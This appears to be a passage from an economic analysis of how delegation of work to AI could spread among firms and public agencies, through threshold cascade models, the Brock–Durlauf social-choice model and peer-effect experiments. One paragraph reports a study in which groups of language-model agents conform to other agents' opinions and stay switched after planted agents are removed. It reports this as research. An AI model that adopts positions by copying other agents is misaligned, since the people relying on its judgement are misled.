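Because the network is large and sparse, a firm connected to this first adopter usually has no other contact that has adopted. A firm with k contacts then adopts only if its threshold φ is no larger than 1/k. Watts calls firms that meet this condition vulnerable. If φ is 0.18, a firm with five contacts is vulnerable, because one contact is 20 per cent of the total, but a firm with six is not, because one contact is only about 17 per cent.

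A cascade can become large only if vulnerable firms are connected to one another across the network. Let pₖ be the share of firms with k contacts, ρₖ the probability that such a firm is vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. The cascade condition is then

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z.

A link from a firm that has just adopted leads to a firm with k contacts with probability kpₖ/z, because more links lead to well-connected firms. That firm adopts with probability ρₖ and then has k − 1 other contacts to influence. Dividing both sides by z therefore makes the sum the average number of new links along which adoption can spread for each link it has already travelled. If this average exceeds 1, adoption can keep spreading.

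For φ = 0.18 and purely random links, the number is 0.98 when firms have one contact on average. It rises to 1.9 with three contacts, then falls to 1.3 with five and 0.9 with six. Large cascades are possible when the average is between about 1.02 and 5.76, a range that Watts calls the cascade window. Below this range the network consists of small, separate groups, and above it most firms have so many contacts that a single adopter is not enough to make them adopt.

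Inside the window, a cascade that takes hold spreads beyond the vulnerable firms, because once they have adopted, other firms see several adopters among their contacts and follow. In the simulations, large cascades reached nearly every firm that had any path to the first adopter, even when the vulnerable firms were a small part of the network.

Cascades occur over a wider range of conditions when firms' thresholds vary, which fits the result for the bell curve. But when the number of contacts varies strongly, with a few hubs and many poorly connected firms, a random shock is less likely to start a cascade. In such a network, a shock that hits a hub is much more likely to start one than a shock that hits an average firm.

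### Why a rare cascade can come without slowing

The two edges of the window look very different to an observer. Near the lower edge, cascades come in all sizes, and small ones are common. Near the upper edge, almost every shock dies out at once, but the rare one that spreads takes over nearly the whole network. In one set of 1,000 trials with 1,000 actors and an average of 6.14 contacts, Watts saw a single large cascade, and it covered the entire system. (The edge lies slightly higher in these finite networks than in the calculation.)

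The shock that sets off a cascade is no larger than the ones that fail, and the network doesn't change between them. The successful shock happens to hit a firm next to the connected group of vulnerable firms, while the others hit firms whose contacts barely react. Because the network is just as stable before the last shock as before the first, recovery doesn't slow before the cascade, and a record of quick recoveries would be falsely reassuring.

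The model still shows a form of slowing, because cascades take longer to finish as the average number of contacts drifts towards either edge of the window. An observer who could time many cascades might notice this, but near the upper edge large cascades are so rare that there may be none to time.

The average number of firms that each firm watches therefore affects whether delegation to AI can spread from a single firm. If insurers follow three or four close rivals, one insurer that dismisses its claims staff could start a cascade. If each insurer compares itself with the entire market, one such case hardly changes the average. The cascade condition assumes that only a small share of firms adopt at first, so it does not cover a shock that hits many firms at once, such as a new product that all of them try in the same month.

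### Copying the crowd and copying successful rivals

In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026) apply these ideas to firms and ask why a profitable digital technology spreads throughout some industries but stalls in others. Their model has 1,000 firms and runs for 100 periods. On average, a traditional firm's value grows by 15 per cent per period and a digital firm's by 150 per cent, though the digital firm's growth fluctuates much more. A firm whose value falls below a minimum goes bankrupt, and a new one takes its place.

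The paper compares two imitation rules. Under the first, a firm adopts when the share of its contacts that are digital reaches the firm's threshold. The second works the same way, except that the firm counts only contacts worth more than itself. In a third version, without imitation, every firm has the same fixed chance of adopting in each period.

In the main comparison, 1 per cent of firms are digital at the start, each firm has four contacts on average, and a tenth of firms have unusually low thresholds. Almirall and colleagues count a run as a cascade only if adoption reaches at least half of firms, goes from 10 to 50 per cent within 45 periods, and rises by at least two percentage points in at least one period.

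| How firms decide | Typical final adoption | Share of runs with a cascade | Periods from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance of adopting | 50% | 0% | 83 |
| Copy the crowd | 1.2% | 0% | not reached |
| Copy more successful contacts | 90% | 99% | 19 |

This does not rule out that firms spread technology by following the crowd, because the usual mean threshold in the model is high, at 70 per cent. A typical firm with four contacts would need three of them to be digital, which almost never happens when only 1 per cent of firms are digital at the start. In the terms of the network model above, few firms are vulnerable. Copying successful contacts makes some firms vulnerable that would not be if they counted all their contacts. If a firm is worth more than all its traditional contacts, a single successful digital contact makes up 100 per cent of the group it looks at.

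The robustness checks support this reading. When Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful digital contacts, cascades disappeared from the network with four contacts per firm. Cascades also disappeared when they divided the number of successful digital contacts by the total number of contacts. In larger neighbourhoods, imitation did involve many examples. With 50 contacts, the typical firm saw about 25 successful digital firms before it adopted, and cascades could occur under the two-contact requirement if enough firms were digital at the start.

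Cascades occurred in every run with 10 to 50 contacts and in none with 100 or more. Almirall and colleagues relate this to limits on how many peers people can follow, but the imitation rule contains no such limit. A more likely reason is that a few early adopters are a negligible share of a large group, which is also why the cascade window has an upper edge.

Network structure matters even when the number of contacts stays the same. If links are mostly local, adoption stays local. As a larger fraction of links leads to random firms elsewhere, the share of runs with a cascade climbs from nearly zero at 0.2 to 48 per cent at 0.4 and 94 per cent at 1. The reported "tipping point" is about 0.41. This sharp difference is between separate runs on different networks, so it does not show that any one network has two stable states under the same conditions, or that recovery slows as the fraction approaches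 0.41.

Their results on thresholds resemble the bell-curve example. With the mean threshold at 70 per cent, cascades occurred in 20 per cent of runs when all firms had the same threshold and in 99 per cent when thresholds varied more. Giving 5 per cent of firms low thresholds, and raising the rest slightly to compensate, produced cascades in 86 per cent of runs. For changes of equal overall size, lowering every firm's threshold sometimes worked better than creating a small group of receptive firms, with cascades in all runs against 74 per cent. Cascades also depended heavily on the position of the first adopters, occurring in 47 per cent of runs when these firms were scattered at random, 88 per cent when they linked separate parts of the network, and 16 per cent when they formed a single cluster.

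Almirall and colleagues present the model as an explanation of a mechanism and acknowledge its limits. They did not fit it to real firms or networks, and they deliberately chose parameters near the point where cascades begin. They also gave digital firms an extreme advantage. In tests with smaller fluctuations in digital returns, cascades never occurred when digital firms grew 1.5 times as fast as traditional ones, but occurred in 8 per cent of runs at twice the speed and 60 per cent at three times. No advantage of that size is visible for AI so far, since most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity. Firms might still imitate rivals whose success has other causes, because the model's rule requires only that a successful firm be digital, not that the technology made it successful.

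### If no firm ever goes back

In most of these simulations, adoption is permanent. Firms never switch back in Watts's network model or in the main version of Almirall and colleagues' model. Wiedermann and colleagues let people join but not leave in their network simulations, although the equation from which they derive hysteresis allows both. Granovetter's simplest version did not account for people leaving the riot, but he recognised that a "reverse bandwagon" was possible if some rioters left and others then lost their nerve.

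Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, study how harmful conduct spreads among the members of an institution and assume that nobody who starts ever stops. This simplifies the mathematics considerably, because they only need to check the first step. If no group of k people can push anyone else past their threshold, no shock to k people can spread. They defend permanence as a reasonable approximation over the length of one cascade, because conduct can become normal or hard to reverse, and they note that a reversible version would belong to a different class of models.

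The question of bistability has a different meaning, however, if delegation is permanent. When firms can stop delegating, a share above the response curve falls back towards it, but when they cannot, the share can only rise or stay the same, and it stops at any level where no further firm wants to join. If the share is pushed up slightly, it does not return, so the population has no stable state in the sense used so far, and no recovery rate.

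Permanent adoption can also make a population much easier to tip. In the invented population of firms at c = 10 per cent, a temporary disturbance has to lift delegation from 14.6 to above 50 per cent to start a cascade. Now suppose that a share q of all firms, picked at random, delegates for good. The new resting point satisfies

x = q + (1 − q)G(x).

Delegation settles at 17.0 per cent when q is 1 per cent, at 19.8 per cent when q is 2 per cent, and at 23.8 per cent when q is 3 per cent. When q reaches 4 per cent, there is no longer a resting point nearby, and delegation climbs to about 87 per cent. If firms cannot go back, four small shocks are together enough to tip the population, even though each would have faded had adoption been reversible.

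In this case, it would still be useful to measure the size and duration of the waves of imitation. Each additional 1 per cent of firms has a larger effect than the one before, and the wave that follows takes longer to settle. The rate at which delegation approaches its new resting point falls from 0.33 after the first shock to 0.25 after the second and 0.16 after the third. An observer who waited for delegation to return to its old level would miss this, because it never does.

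The high state is also permanent, but only because firms are assumed unable to stop delegating. Under that assumption, neither worse AI nor a higher price can reduce delegation, even if firms ignore one another. Such a model can explain how delegation spreads, but it is not evidence that delegation would be hard to reverse. When Almirall and colleagues let firms abandon the technology, cascades were about as common, occurring in 55 per cent of runs compared with 47 per cent when firms could not abandon it. Their cascades therefore do not depend on permanence, but this comparison does not show whether adoption would survive if the technology lost its advantage.

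Even if no real firm ever stopped delegating to AI, that would not show whether firms continue because their rivals delegate or because they no longer have the staff to do the work themselves.

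## The Brock–Durlauf model of choice under social pressure

Threshold models take each actor's threshold as given. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) starts from what each actor gains from a choice and shows that several equilibria appear once social influence exceeds a certain strength. The model has only three parameters, so one can calculate exactly when delegation to AI would have two stable states and how recovery from small disturbances would slow before a switch from one state to the other.

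### From a payoff to a response curve

An organisation decides whether to delegate a function. Let ω be +1 if it delegates and −1 if it does not, and let m be the average of ω over all organisations. Then m runs from −1, when nobody delegates, to +1, when everybody does, and the delegation share is x = (1 + m)/2. The organisation's payoff is

V(ω) = hω + Jωm + ε(ω).

The first term is the private advantage of delegating. Switching changes ω by 2, so an organisation that ignores the others values delegation 2h more than the alternative. The second term rewards agreement with the majority, with strength J. Replacing it with a penalty for deviating from the average, −(J/2)(ω − m)², leads to the same choices, because Jωm is the only part of the expanded square that depends on ω. The third term covers everything specific to one organisation at one moment, such as a manager's enthusiasm or a bad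 product demonstration.

The organisation delegates if V(+1) exceeds V(−1), which means that ε(−1) − ε(+1) is less than 2(h + Jm). Brock and Durlauf give this random difference a logistic distribution, a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. A large β therefore means that chance and individual circumstances matter little. The share that chooses to delegate is

G = 1/(1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm))),

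and the corresponding average choice, 2G − 1, equals tanh(β(h + Jm)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. Delegation is at rest when the average choice reproduces itself:

m = tanh(β(h + Jm)).

Away from rest, the law of motion from the first section becomes dm/dt = tanh(β(h + Jm)) − m.

### The condition for two stable states

The response curve has slope βJ(1 − m²) at a resting point, and its slope never exceeds βJ. If βJ is 1 or less, the curve crosses the diagonal only once for any h. If βJ is greater than 1 and h is close enough to zero, there are two stable states. A large positive h leaves only the high state, and a large negative h leaves only the low one.

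The folds lie where the slope equals 1, at m = ±√(1 − 1/βJ). Putting this value back into the equation for m gives the limit on h:

β|h| < βJ·s − artanh(s), with s = √(1 − 1/βJ),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit on β|h| is only 0.02 when βJ is 1.1, but 0.21 when βJ is 1.5 and 0.53 when it is 2. Influence barely above the critical strength therefore produces two stable states only if the private case for delegation is almost exactly balanced.

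Ostasiewicz, Tyc and colleagues show in *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* that models of this kind are equivalent to threshold models when everyone responds to the same average. Here the average threshold is ½(1 − h/J), so a higher private advantage lowers it, and the standard deviation of the thresholds is about 45/(βJ) percentage points. The density of thresholds peaks at exactly βJ, so the condition βJ > 1 matches the density condition in the previous section. Some organisations have thresholds below zero or above 100 per cent and decide regardless of others.

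Granovetter's crowd has an average threshold of 25 per cent, for which the formula requires a standard deviation below about 12.6 points. Granovetter found 12.2 with a normal distribution, so the exact shape of the bell curve makes little difference.

### A rise in h and the way back

In the table, βJ = 1.5 and h rises slowly from a low value, as it would if AI became better or cheaper, and then falls again. The second column gives the share of organisations that would delegate if they ignored each other. The recovery rate is for the path with rising h.

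| βh | Share without influence | Share as h rises | Recovery rate as h rises | Share as h falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 35% | 3.2% | 0.81 | 3.2% |
| −0.2 | 40% | 4.1% | 0.76 | 82.4% |
| −0.1 | 45% | 5.3% | 0.70 | 90.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 7.1% | 0.61 | 92.9% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 9.9% | 0.46 | 94.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 17.6% | 0.13 | 95.9% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 96.8% | 0.81 | 96.8% |

The low state disappears at βh ≈ 0.21, where delegation jumps from 21 to 96 per cent. Just before the jump, 60 per cent of organisations would delegate on their own judgement, but seeing most of their peers hold back keeps the actual share to about a fifth.

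The recovery rate, 1 − βJ(1 − m²), falls from 0.61 at βh = 0 to 0.46 at 0.1 and to zero at the fold, with most of the decline coming after 0.1. If organisations reconsider once a year, a small deviation halves in 1.1 years at βh = 0, in 1.5 years at 0.1 and in 5.3 years at 0.2. If βh rose by 0.05 a year, the population would go from 0.1 to the fold in about two years, barely long enough to observe one or two deviations fade. The low state also becomes easier to upset as βh rises. At βh = 0.1 a disturbance has to lift delegation from 10 to above 40 per cent to tip the population, but at 0.2 a rise from 18 to just over 25 per cent is enough.

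As h falls again, delegation changes little at βh ≈ 0.21. It is still at 93 per cent when h returns to zero, and it collapses only at βh ≈ −0.21, from 79 to 4 per cent. The hysteresis loop is therefore about 0.42 wide on the βh scale. In terms of private judgement, delegation becomes widespread when 60 per cent of organisations would favour it for their own reasons, and it then collapses only when fewer than 40 per cent would.

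### Weaker influence gives a steep but reversible change

With βJ = 0.8, the same rise in h produces no jump. Delegation grows from 21 per cent at βh = −0.2 to 50 per cent at 0 and 79 per cent at 0.2, and retraces the same path when h falls. Social influence still accounts for much of this growth, since without it delegation would grow only from 40 to 60 per cent. An observer who saw the share nearly quadruple might well conclude, wrongly, that it had passed a tipping point.

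The recovery rate would make that mistake more likely, because it drops from 0.47 at βh = −0.2 to 0.20 at zero and then climbs back to 0.47. It is lowest at zero because the response curve is steepest where organisations are evenly divided.

This case could have two stable states if organisations cared about one another's payoffs. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (Holehouse and Pollitt, 2022) compares selfish actors with altruistic ones, who choose whatever raises the population's total payoff. An altruist who joins the majority counts both its own gain from agreement and the gain to everyone who already agrees, which doubles the effective J. A βJ of 0.8 then has the effect of 1.6. Such a population settles on one option faster, but if it settles on the worse one, it takes much longer to leave. Agencies that adopt common systems for the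 benefit of the whole government could face the same risk, although a central planner who compared the two end states could pick the better one.

### The link to magnets

Physicists used the equation for m before economists did, in the Ising model of a magnet. Each atom in that model points up or down and tends to align with the others. In the mean-field, or Curie–Weiss, version, which gives the equation for m, every atom responds to the average of all the others. The private advantage h corresponds to an outside magnetic field, J to the coupling between atoms, and β to the inverse of temperature. When the field is removed, the magnet keeps its magnetisation if it is cold enough that βJ is above 1, and loses it if βJ is below 1.

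According to *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007), Hans Föllmer was the first to apply the Ising model to an economy, and Brock, Durlauf and others took up such models in the 1990s. The mathematics carries over from physics, but Ostasiewicz and colleagues warn against pushing the analogy too far. No law of nature underlies "social temperature" as one does physical temperature, so researchers cannot measure β with an instrument or assume that it stays constant when other conditions change.

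Populations of language models allow an unusually direct test of the equation. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeatedly picked one model at random from a group, told it the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. The tanh curve fitted the answers well for almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the fitted values implied two stable states for more than 60 per cent of the pairs.

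De Marzo and colleagues also observed the predicted hysteresis. When they added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents, the group switched sides on a question about gender and did not switch back after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, for which the theory predicted a single stable state, even 225 such agents shifted the group only temporarily. Across models and questions, the observed tipping points clustered around the calculated ones.

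This is good evidence that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but De Marzo and colleagues built most of those assumptions into the experiment. Every agent saw the whole group, and none remembered earlier rounds or had anything to lose by switching. Organisations that delegate claims handling or benefit decisions differ on each of these points.

### What h, J and β could stand for

The parameters need a translation before anyone can apply the model to organisations. The table suggests one.

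| Parameter | Firms | Public agencies |
|---|---|---|
| h, private advantage | Savings in wages and time, minus the cost of AI, of checking its work and of liability | Shorter backlogs and lower spending, minus the cost of giving reasons and hearing appeals |
| J, influence of others | Shared software standards, customers who expect rivals' speed, less blame for a mistake that everyone makes | Precedents set by other agencies, joint procurement, protection from criticism when a practice is common |
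| β, uniformity of choices | High if firms have similar costs and rely on the same consultants and benchmarks | High if agencies work under the same budget rules and legal advice |

A pressure belongs in J if it grows as others delegate, and in h if it does not. For example, a ministry raises h when it orders every agency to use AI, but adds to J when it recommends whatever most agencies already do.

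J also covers more than the wish to conform. Holehouse and Pollitt apply the model to two competing technologies and divide J into improvements that come with wider use, price changes caused by that use, and infrastructure already in place. *The partial adoption trap* (2026), on AI in health care, describes another source. Full and partial adoption can both be stable there if an adopter's share of the system-wide benefit outweighs the extra cost of full adoption and the private benefit the adopter gives up. All these forces have the same effect in the model, so an authority could not tell from an estimate of J which one it should try to weaken.

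A change in β alone can create a second stable state. If agencies begin to use the same assessment template for AI products, their private judgements become more alike and β rises. This may push βJ past 1 even though neither the products nor the pressure to conform has changed. If h is exactly zero, recovery slows towards zero as βJ approaches 1. The state at 50 per cent then loses its stability, and delegation drifts gradually towards one side instead of jumping.

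Holehouse and Pollitt note that data on who chose what can identify only the products βh and βJ, not β, h and J separately. Any estimate of how strongly firms influence one another is therefore relative to how much they differ.

### Small populations

The equation for m describes an infinitely large population, but an industry or a tier of government may have a few dozen members. Holehouse and Pollitt solve the model for any finite number N. In their version, the number of delegating organisations rises or falls by one at random times, and they calculate the probability of each possible number at every later moment. The same solution applies to the mean-field Ising model with a finite number of atoms.

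One of their examples also has βJ = 1.5, with 50 actors and a slight advantage for one option (βh = 0.025). Starting from an even split, the population soon gathers around one of the two states. The probabilities then take about 1,289 units of time to reach their long-run values. If organisations reconsider once a year, that is almost 1,300 years, whereas a small deviation from either state fades in a year or two. Chance can move a finite population from one state to the other, but the average wait grows exponentially with its size, N.

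Such long waits can make the model's parameters hard to estimate. Holehouse and Pollitt simulated data with known parameters and tried to recover them. When the simulated population had stayed near one state throughout, the estimates were badly wrong, even from a long record, because a model with a single stable state fit the data just as well. The estimates were much better when the population had visited both states, and better still when the data covered many separate populations. A country where delegation has always been low therefore offers little evidence on whether a stable state with high delegation exists.

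### The weakest assumptions

The easiest assumption to doubt is equal influence, meaning that each organisation responds to the average of all the others. An insurer may watch three rivals, and a tax authority may look to its counterparts in neighbouring countries. The average works well when actors have many contacts, and Holehouse and Pollitt repeat a warning from Brock, Durlauf and the economist Alan Kirman against overemphasising networks without evidence that they matter. Simulations by Almirall and colleagues give some reason to think that networks matter for firms.

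The model also needs organisations to know how many others delegate. Brock and Durlauf assume that expectations are correct in equilibrium, but correct expectations do not determine which equilibrium occurs. At βh = 0, if every organisation expected 93 per cent to delegate, 93 per cent would do so at their next review, even if hardly any had delegated before. Basins of attraction and recovery rates make sense only if organisations respond to the share they currently see. Ostasiewicz and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and call such expectations myopic.

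Organisations' errors about the current share can matter as much as the share itself, because an overestimate has the same effect as a higher h. With βJ = 1.5 and h = 0, the low state disappears if all organisations overestimate delegation by just seven percentage points. Such errors are plausible because published figures mostly count use of AI, which is far more common than delegation.

The random term raises a further difficulty. If organisations draw it afresh at every review, then in the low state at βh = 0, where 7 per cent delegate, each of those organisations has a 93 per cent chance of stopping at its next review. This is unrealistic for an insurer, which would have to dismiss and rehire its claims staff as it switched. Treating the differences between organisations as permanent is more realistic, because the same 7 per cent then keep delegating. Gordon and colleagues show that the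 two versions lead to the same overall share only under restrictive conditions, which include an infinite population and organisations that respond to the current share. Ostasiewicz and colleagues add a tendency to repeat one's previous choice. This gives each organisation one threshold for starting to delegate and another for stopping, so a single response curve no longer describes the population.

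The assumption most likely to fail for delegation is that h does not depend on what organisations have done before. An agency that has lost its caseworkers gains more from AI than one that still employs them, so delegation raises h. If it raised βh by 0.1 in the example, outside conditions would have to worsen to −0.31 instead of −0.21 before delegation collapsed. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), this kind of feedback produces two stable states even if no one wants to conform. As more people use AI, a larger share of non-users have only recently given it up and have not yet regained their skill, which makes working without AI less productive on average.

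The delegation share alone then no longer describes the population's state. Frigerio and colleagues track average skill alongside adoption, and the boundary between the two basins in their model is a curve in the plane of skill and adoption. Two populations with the same share of AI users can end up in opposite states if only one has kept its skills.

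## Measuring how strongly firms respond to one another

In both the threshold models and the Brock–Durlauf model, delegation can have two stable states only if the slope of the response curve exceeds one somewhere. In principle, one could measure this slope by holding the quality and price of AI fixed, raising the share of a firm's peers that delegate by one percentage point, and recording how many points the share of firms that want to delegate rises. Two field experiments have measured something close to this, but for the adoption of AI and robots rather than for delegation.

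### The reflection problem

An obvious approach is to check whether firms delegate more in industries where delegation is common. Suppose 40 per cent of firms delegate in one industry and 20 per cent in another. If a share a would delegate regardless of the others and the response curve has a constant slope b, then x = a + bx, so

x = a/(1 − b).

If firms don't influence one another (b = 0), a is 40 per cent in the first industry and 20 per cent in the second. With b = 0.5, a is 20 and 10 per cent, and with b = 0.8 it is 8 and 4 per cent. All three values of b fit the data perfectly.

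Regressing each firm's choice on the average choice in its industry gives a slope of exactly 1 whenever industry averages differ, however strongly firms respond to one another. This is because the choices of the firms in an industry always average to the industry average. Leaving each firm out of the average changes little when industries are large. A researcher who mistook this estimate for the slope of the response curve would conclude that every economy was on the verge of tipping.

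The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993, because watching a person and their mirror image move together does not reveal which one causes the other to move. Manski separated three reasons why members of a group behave alike: they may respond to what the others do, to what the others are like, or to conditions they all face. Insurers might delegate because their competitors do, because their competitors are large and well funded, or because claims staff have become expensive everywhere. Only a response to what others do creates the feedback that two stable states require.

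The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* gives a new tax break and a labour shortage as examples of common causes that could lead two firms to adopt AI at the same time. Advertising by drug companies was the common cause that made the Illinois doctors seem to copy one another.

To avoid this problem, a researcher needs something that changes peers' behaviour, or a firm's beliefs about it, without changing the firm's own circumstances. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, cite earlier studies that used changes in research tax incentives, or American hospital systems that operate in several local markets. They used a simpler method, telling randomly selected firms how many of their competitors had adopted.

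### Telling Italian firms about their competitors

Cullen and colleagues added questions to the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms with at least 20 employees, and about 3,080 firms answered them. Each firm first guessed what share of its competitors, meaning firms of similar size in the same sector, used AI or robots. The researchers then gave a random half of the firms the figure from the previous year's survey, which ranged from 13 per cent for larger hotels and restaurants to 61 per cent for larger firms in some branches of manufacturing. Finally, every firm predicted what share of its competitors would use these technologies by 2027, and said whether it planned to use predictive AI, generative AI or robots itself by then.

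Among firms that were not told what share of their competitors had adopted, 93 per cent had guessed too low by at least 2.5 percentage points, and the average guess was 24.6 points too low. Receiving the figure raised the share of competitors that firms expected to adopt from 19.3 to 27.4 per cent, and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6 to 44.3 per cent. The share planning to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points, but neither change differs significantly from zero.

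To get a slope from these changes, Cullen and colleagues compared firms that had been wrong by the same amount, only some of which then received the figure. For each point by which a firm had underestimated its competitors, the figure raised its expectation by 0.34 points and its probability of planning to use robots by 0.24 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one more point of expected adoption on a firm's probability of planning to use robots, which is 0.704 points in a February 2026 revision and 0.735 in another version of the abstract. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly the figure moved expectations, is 132, far above the usual minimum of 10.

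Most respondents filled in the questionnaire by themselves and could change their first guess after seeing the true figure, and some apparently did. Cullen and colleagues therefore replaced all first guesses with predictions based on firms' characteristics. These predictions avoid the problem but are less exact.

The study also illustrates the reflection problem. Among firms that received no figure, those that expected more competitors to adopt were more likely to plan to use each of the three technologies. When the experiment raised some firms' expectations at random, only their plans to use robots changed. The correlation alone would have suggested that firms copy each other's use of AI, but the experiment gives no clear evidence that they do.

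Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between robots and AI. First, about half of the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Second, robots are an established technology that most of their users rely on extensively. Most users of AI were still experimenting with it, so a competitor's use of AI may have seemed less urgent.

### AI investment in twelve euro-area countries

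Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, ran a similar experiment in a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission covering the last quarter of 2025. Their sample has 3,316 firms in twelve countries, and more than half have fewer than 15 workers. Firms guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. A random half then learned both actual shares.

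Firms that received the figures expected 27.9 per cent of their domestic peers to invest in AI over the next twelve months, while the other firms expected 23.6 per cent. For Germany, France and Italy, they expected 31.5 per cent, compared with 28.2 per cent among the other firms. They also planned to put 10.1 per cent of their own investment into AI, compared with 8.3 per cent for the other firms.

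Firms often misjudged domestic and foreign peers by different amounts, so Baumann and colleagues could estimate separate effects. Each additional point of investment that a firm expected from its domestic peers raised the planned AI share of its own investment by 0.570 points. Expectations about foreign peers had no significant effect. For each point by which a firm had underestimated its domestic peers, the figures raised its expectation of them by 0.26 points. The F-statistic is only 12 because the figures moved expectations less clearly than in Italy.

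The table compares the results. Its intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of each estimate.

| Firm's own plan | Effect of one more point of expected peer adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use robots by 2027 (Italy) | 0.70 | 0.31 to 1.10 |
| Use predictive AI by 2027 (Italy) | 0.02 | −0.46 to 0.50 |
| Use generative AI by 2027 (Italy) | 0.07 | −0.39 to 0.52 |
| Share of investment going to AI, domestic peers (euro area) | 0.57 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
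| Share of investment going to AI, foreign peers (euro area) | −0.22 | −0.53 to 0.09 |
| Any investment in AI, domestic peers (euro area) | 0.54 | −0.22 to 1.31 |

The two studies measure different decisions about AI, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. The Italian firms said whether they would use AI at all, while the main euro-area result concerns how much firms would spend on it. When Baumann and colleagues looked at whether firms would invest anything in AI, their estimate was too imprecise to distinguish the effect from zero or from 1. Both studies are therefore consistent with the idea that news about competitors makes firms commit more money to AI without bringing in many that would otherwise have stayed out.

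An experiment by Menkhoff with German firms, which Cullen and colleagues summarise, increased AI adoption. But firms received information about productivity gains as well as adoption rates in their industry, so the effect cannot be attributed to peers alone.

### What a constant slope of 0.57 would imply

Suppose the response curve for AI has a slope of 0.57 at every level of adoption. If a subsidy persuades 1 per cent of firms to adopt, they draw in another 0.57 per cent, who draw in 0.32 per cent, and so on. The total is about 2.3 per cent of firms, and economists call the factor 1/(1 − 0.57) the social multiplier. A constant slope below 1 allows only one stable state, so adoption would return to its old level if the subsidy were removed.

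The social multiplier is the inverse of the recovery rate, since both depend on 1 − b. The table applies this to the euro-area estimate, the two ends of its interval and the estimate for Italian robots, assuming firms reconsider once a year on average.

| Constant slope | Social multiplier | Recovery rate | Years for a small deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| 0.57 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 1.6 |
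| 0.70 | 3.4 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 9.7 | 0.10 | 6.7 |

If the slope is constant, deviations fade equally slowly at every quality and price of AI. An observer who found that they took almost seven years to halve could therefore conclude that firms influence one another strongly, but not that a switch was coming.

Baumann and colleagues interpret their estimate with a linear model of this kind and assume that the total strength of influence is below 1. The model therefore has a single equilibrium regardless of the data, so the study is not evidence that real firms have only one.

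### The two sides of the 0.57 have different units

The estimate of 0.57 relates the share of a firm's investment budget that goes to AI to the share of its competitors that invest in AI, whereas the slope of the response curve relates one share of firms to another. If a firm raises AI from 7 to 8 per cent of its investment, the share of firms that invest in AI stays the same, so its competitors have nothing new to respond to, at least as the survey question measures it.

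Baumann and colleagues also express their result as an elasticity of 1.6, which means that a 1 per cent rise in the share of peers a firm expects to invest in AI raises its own planned AI spending by about 1.6 per cent. If each investing firm spends a fixed amount, peers' spending also rises by 1 per cent, so the slope of a firm's spending against its peers' spending would be 1.6 at the average, with an interval from about 0.7 to 2.5. This conversion is fragile because firms seem to apply a stricter standard to others than to themselves. About three-quarters of them planned to invest something in AI, yet they expected only a quarter of their peers to do so. Still, if a plausible change of units turns 0.57 into 1.6, we cannot conclude from the original estimate that the slope is below 1.

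The Italian estimates compare plans to adopt with expected adoption, so their units match better. However, the question about competitors covered AI and robots together. If only half of the additional adopters a firm expected used robots, and only those affected its own plans, the slope for robots would be 1.4 instead of 0.7. By the same reasoning, the upper limits for AI in the table would double from about 0.5 to about 1.

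### An average can hide a steep stretch

Even a perfect estimate in the right units could be below 1 in a population with two stable states. The response curve cannot start below zero or end above 100 per cent, so its average slope over the whole range cannot exceed 1. In the invented population from the first section, the average slope is 0.8 and the slope exceeds 1 only between 30 and 70 per cent, but that is enough to produce two stable states when c = 10 per cent.

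If Cullen and colleagues had run their experiment in that population and raised expectations from 19.3 to 27.4 per cent, as they did on average in Italy, they would have measured a slope of 0.86. They would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that there was a single stable state. Expectations in the euro-area experiment also averaged less than 30 per cent. Some firms in both studies expected much higher adoption, but a single coefficient combines their responses with everyone else's. It also gives more weight to firms whose initial expectations were far off and who revised them a lot.

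In that family of curves, two stable states require an average above two-thirds, so an average of 0.57 would rule them out. An average of 0.704 would allow them, but only if between 14.4 and 15.2 per cent of firms delegated regardless of what others did, a range so narrow that the population would soon move past it as AI improved. A response curve that rises more abruptly could have two stable states with a lower average. If firms respond to one another about as strongly as these experiments suggest, having two stable states depends on many firms having similar thresholds.

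### From plans to delegation

Both experiments recorded what firms said they would do. As the UCLA Anderson Review points out, the researchers in Italy did not check whether firms carried out their plans, though a later survey could. Some firms may have reported higher plans because they felt the message called for it. Cullen and colleagues consider this unlikely, because plans for AI should then have risen too. Even a sincere change of plan may only bring forward a purchase the firm would have made in 2028 anyway, which speeds up adoption without changing its eventual level.

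Adopting AI is also a much smaller step than delegating to it. A firm that would try a chatbot because its rivals have one may want better reasons before it dismisses its claims staff, so the slope for delegation may be lower. But the Italian firms responded to news about robots, which do work that people used to do and which most users rely on extensively. Delegation to AI resembles that more than it resembles the experimental use of AI in 2025, so the estimate of 0.704 may be the better guide. The Harvard Business School AI Institute forecasts that competitors will influence one another's use of generative AI in the same way once the technology matures.

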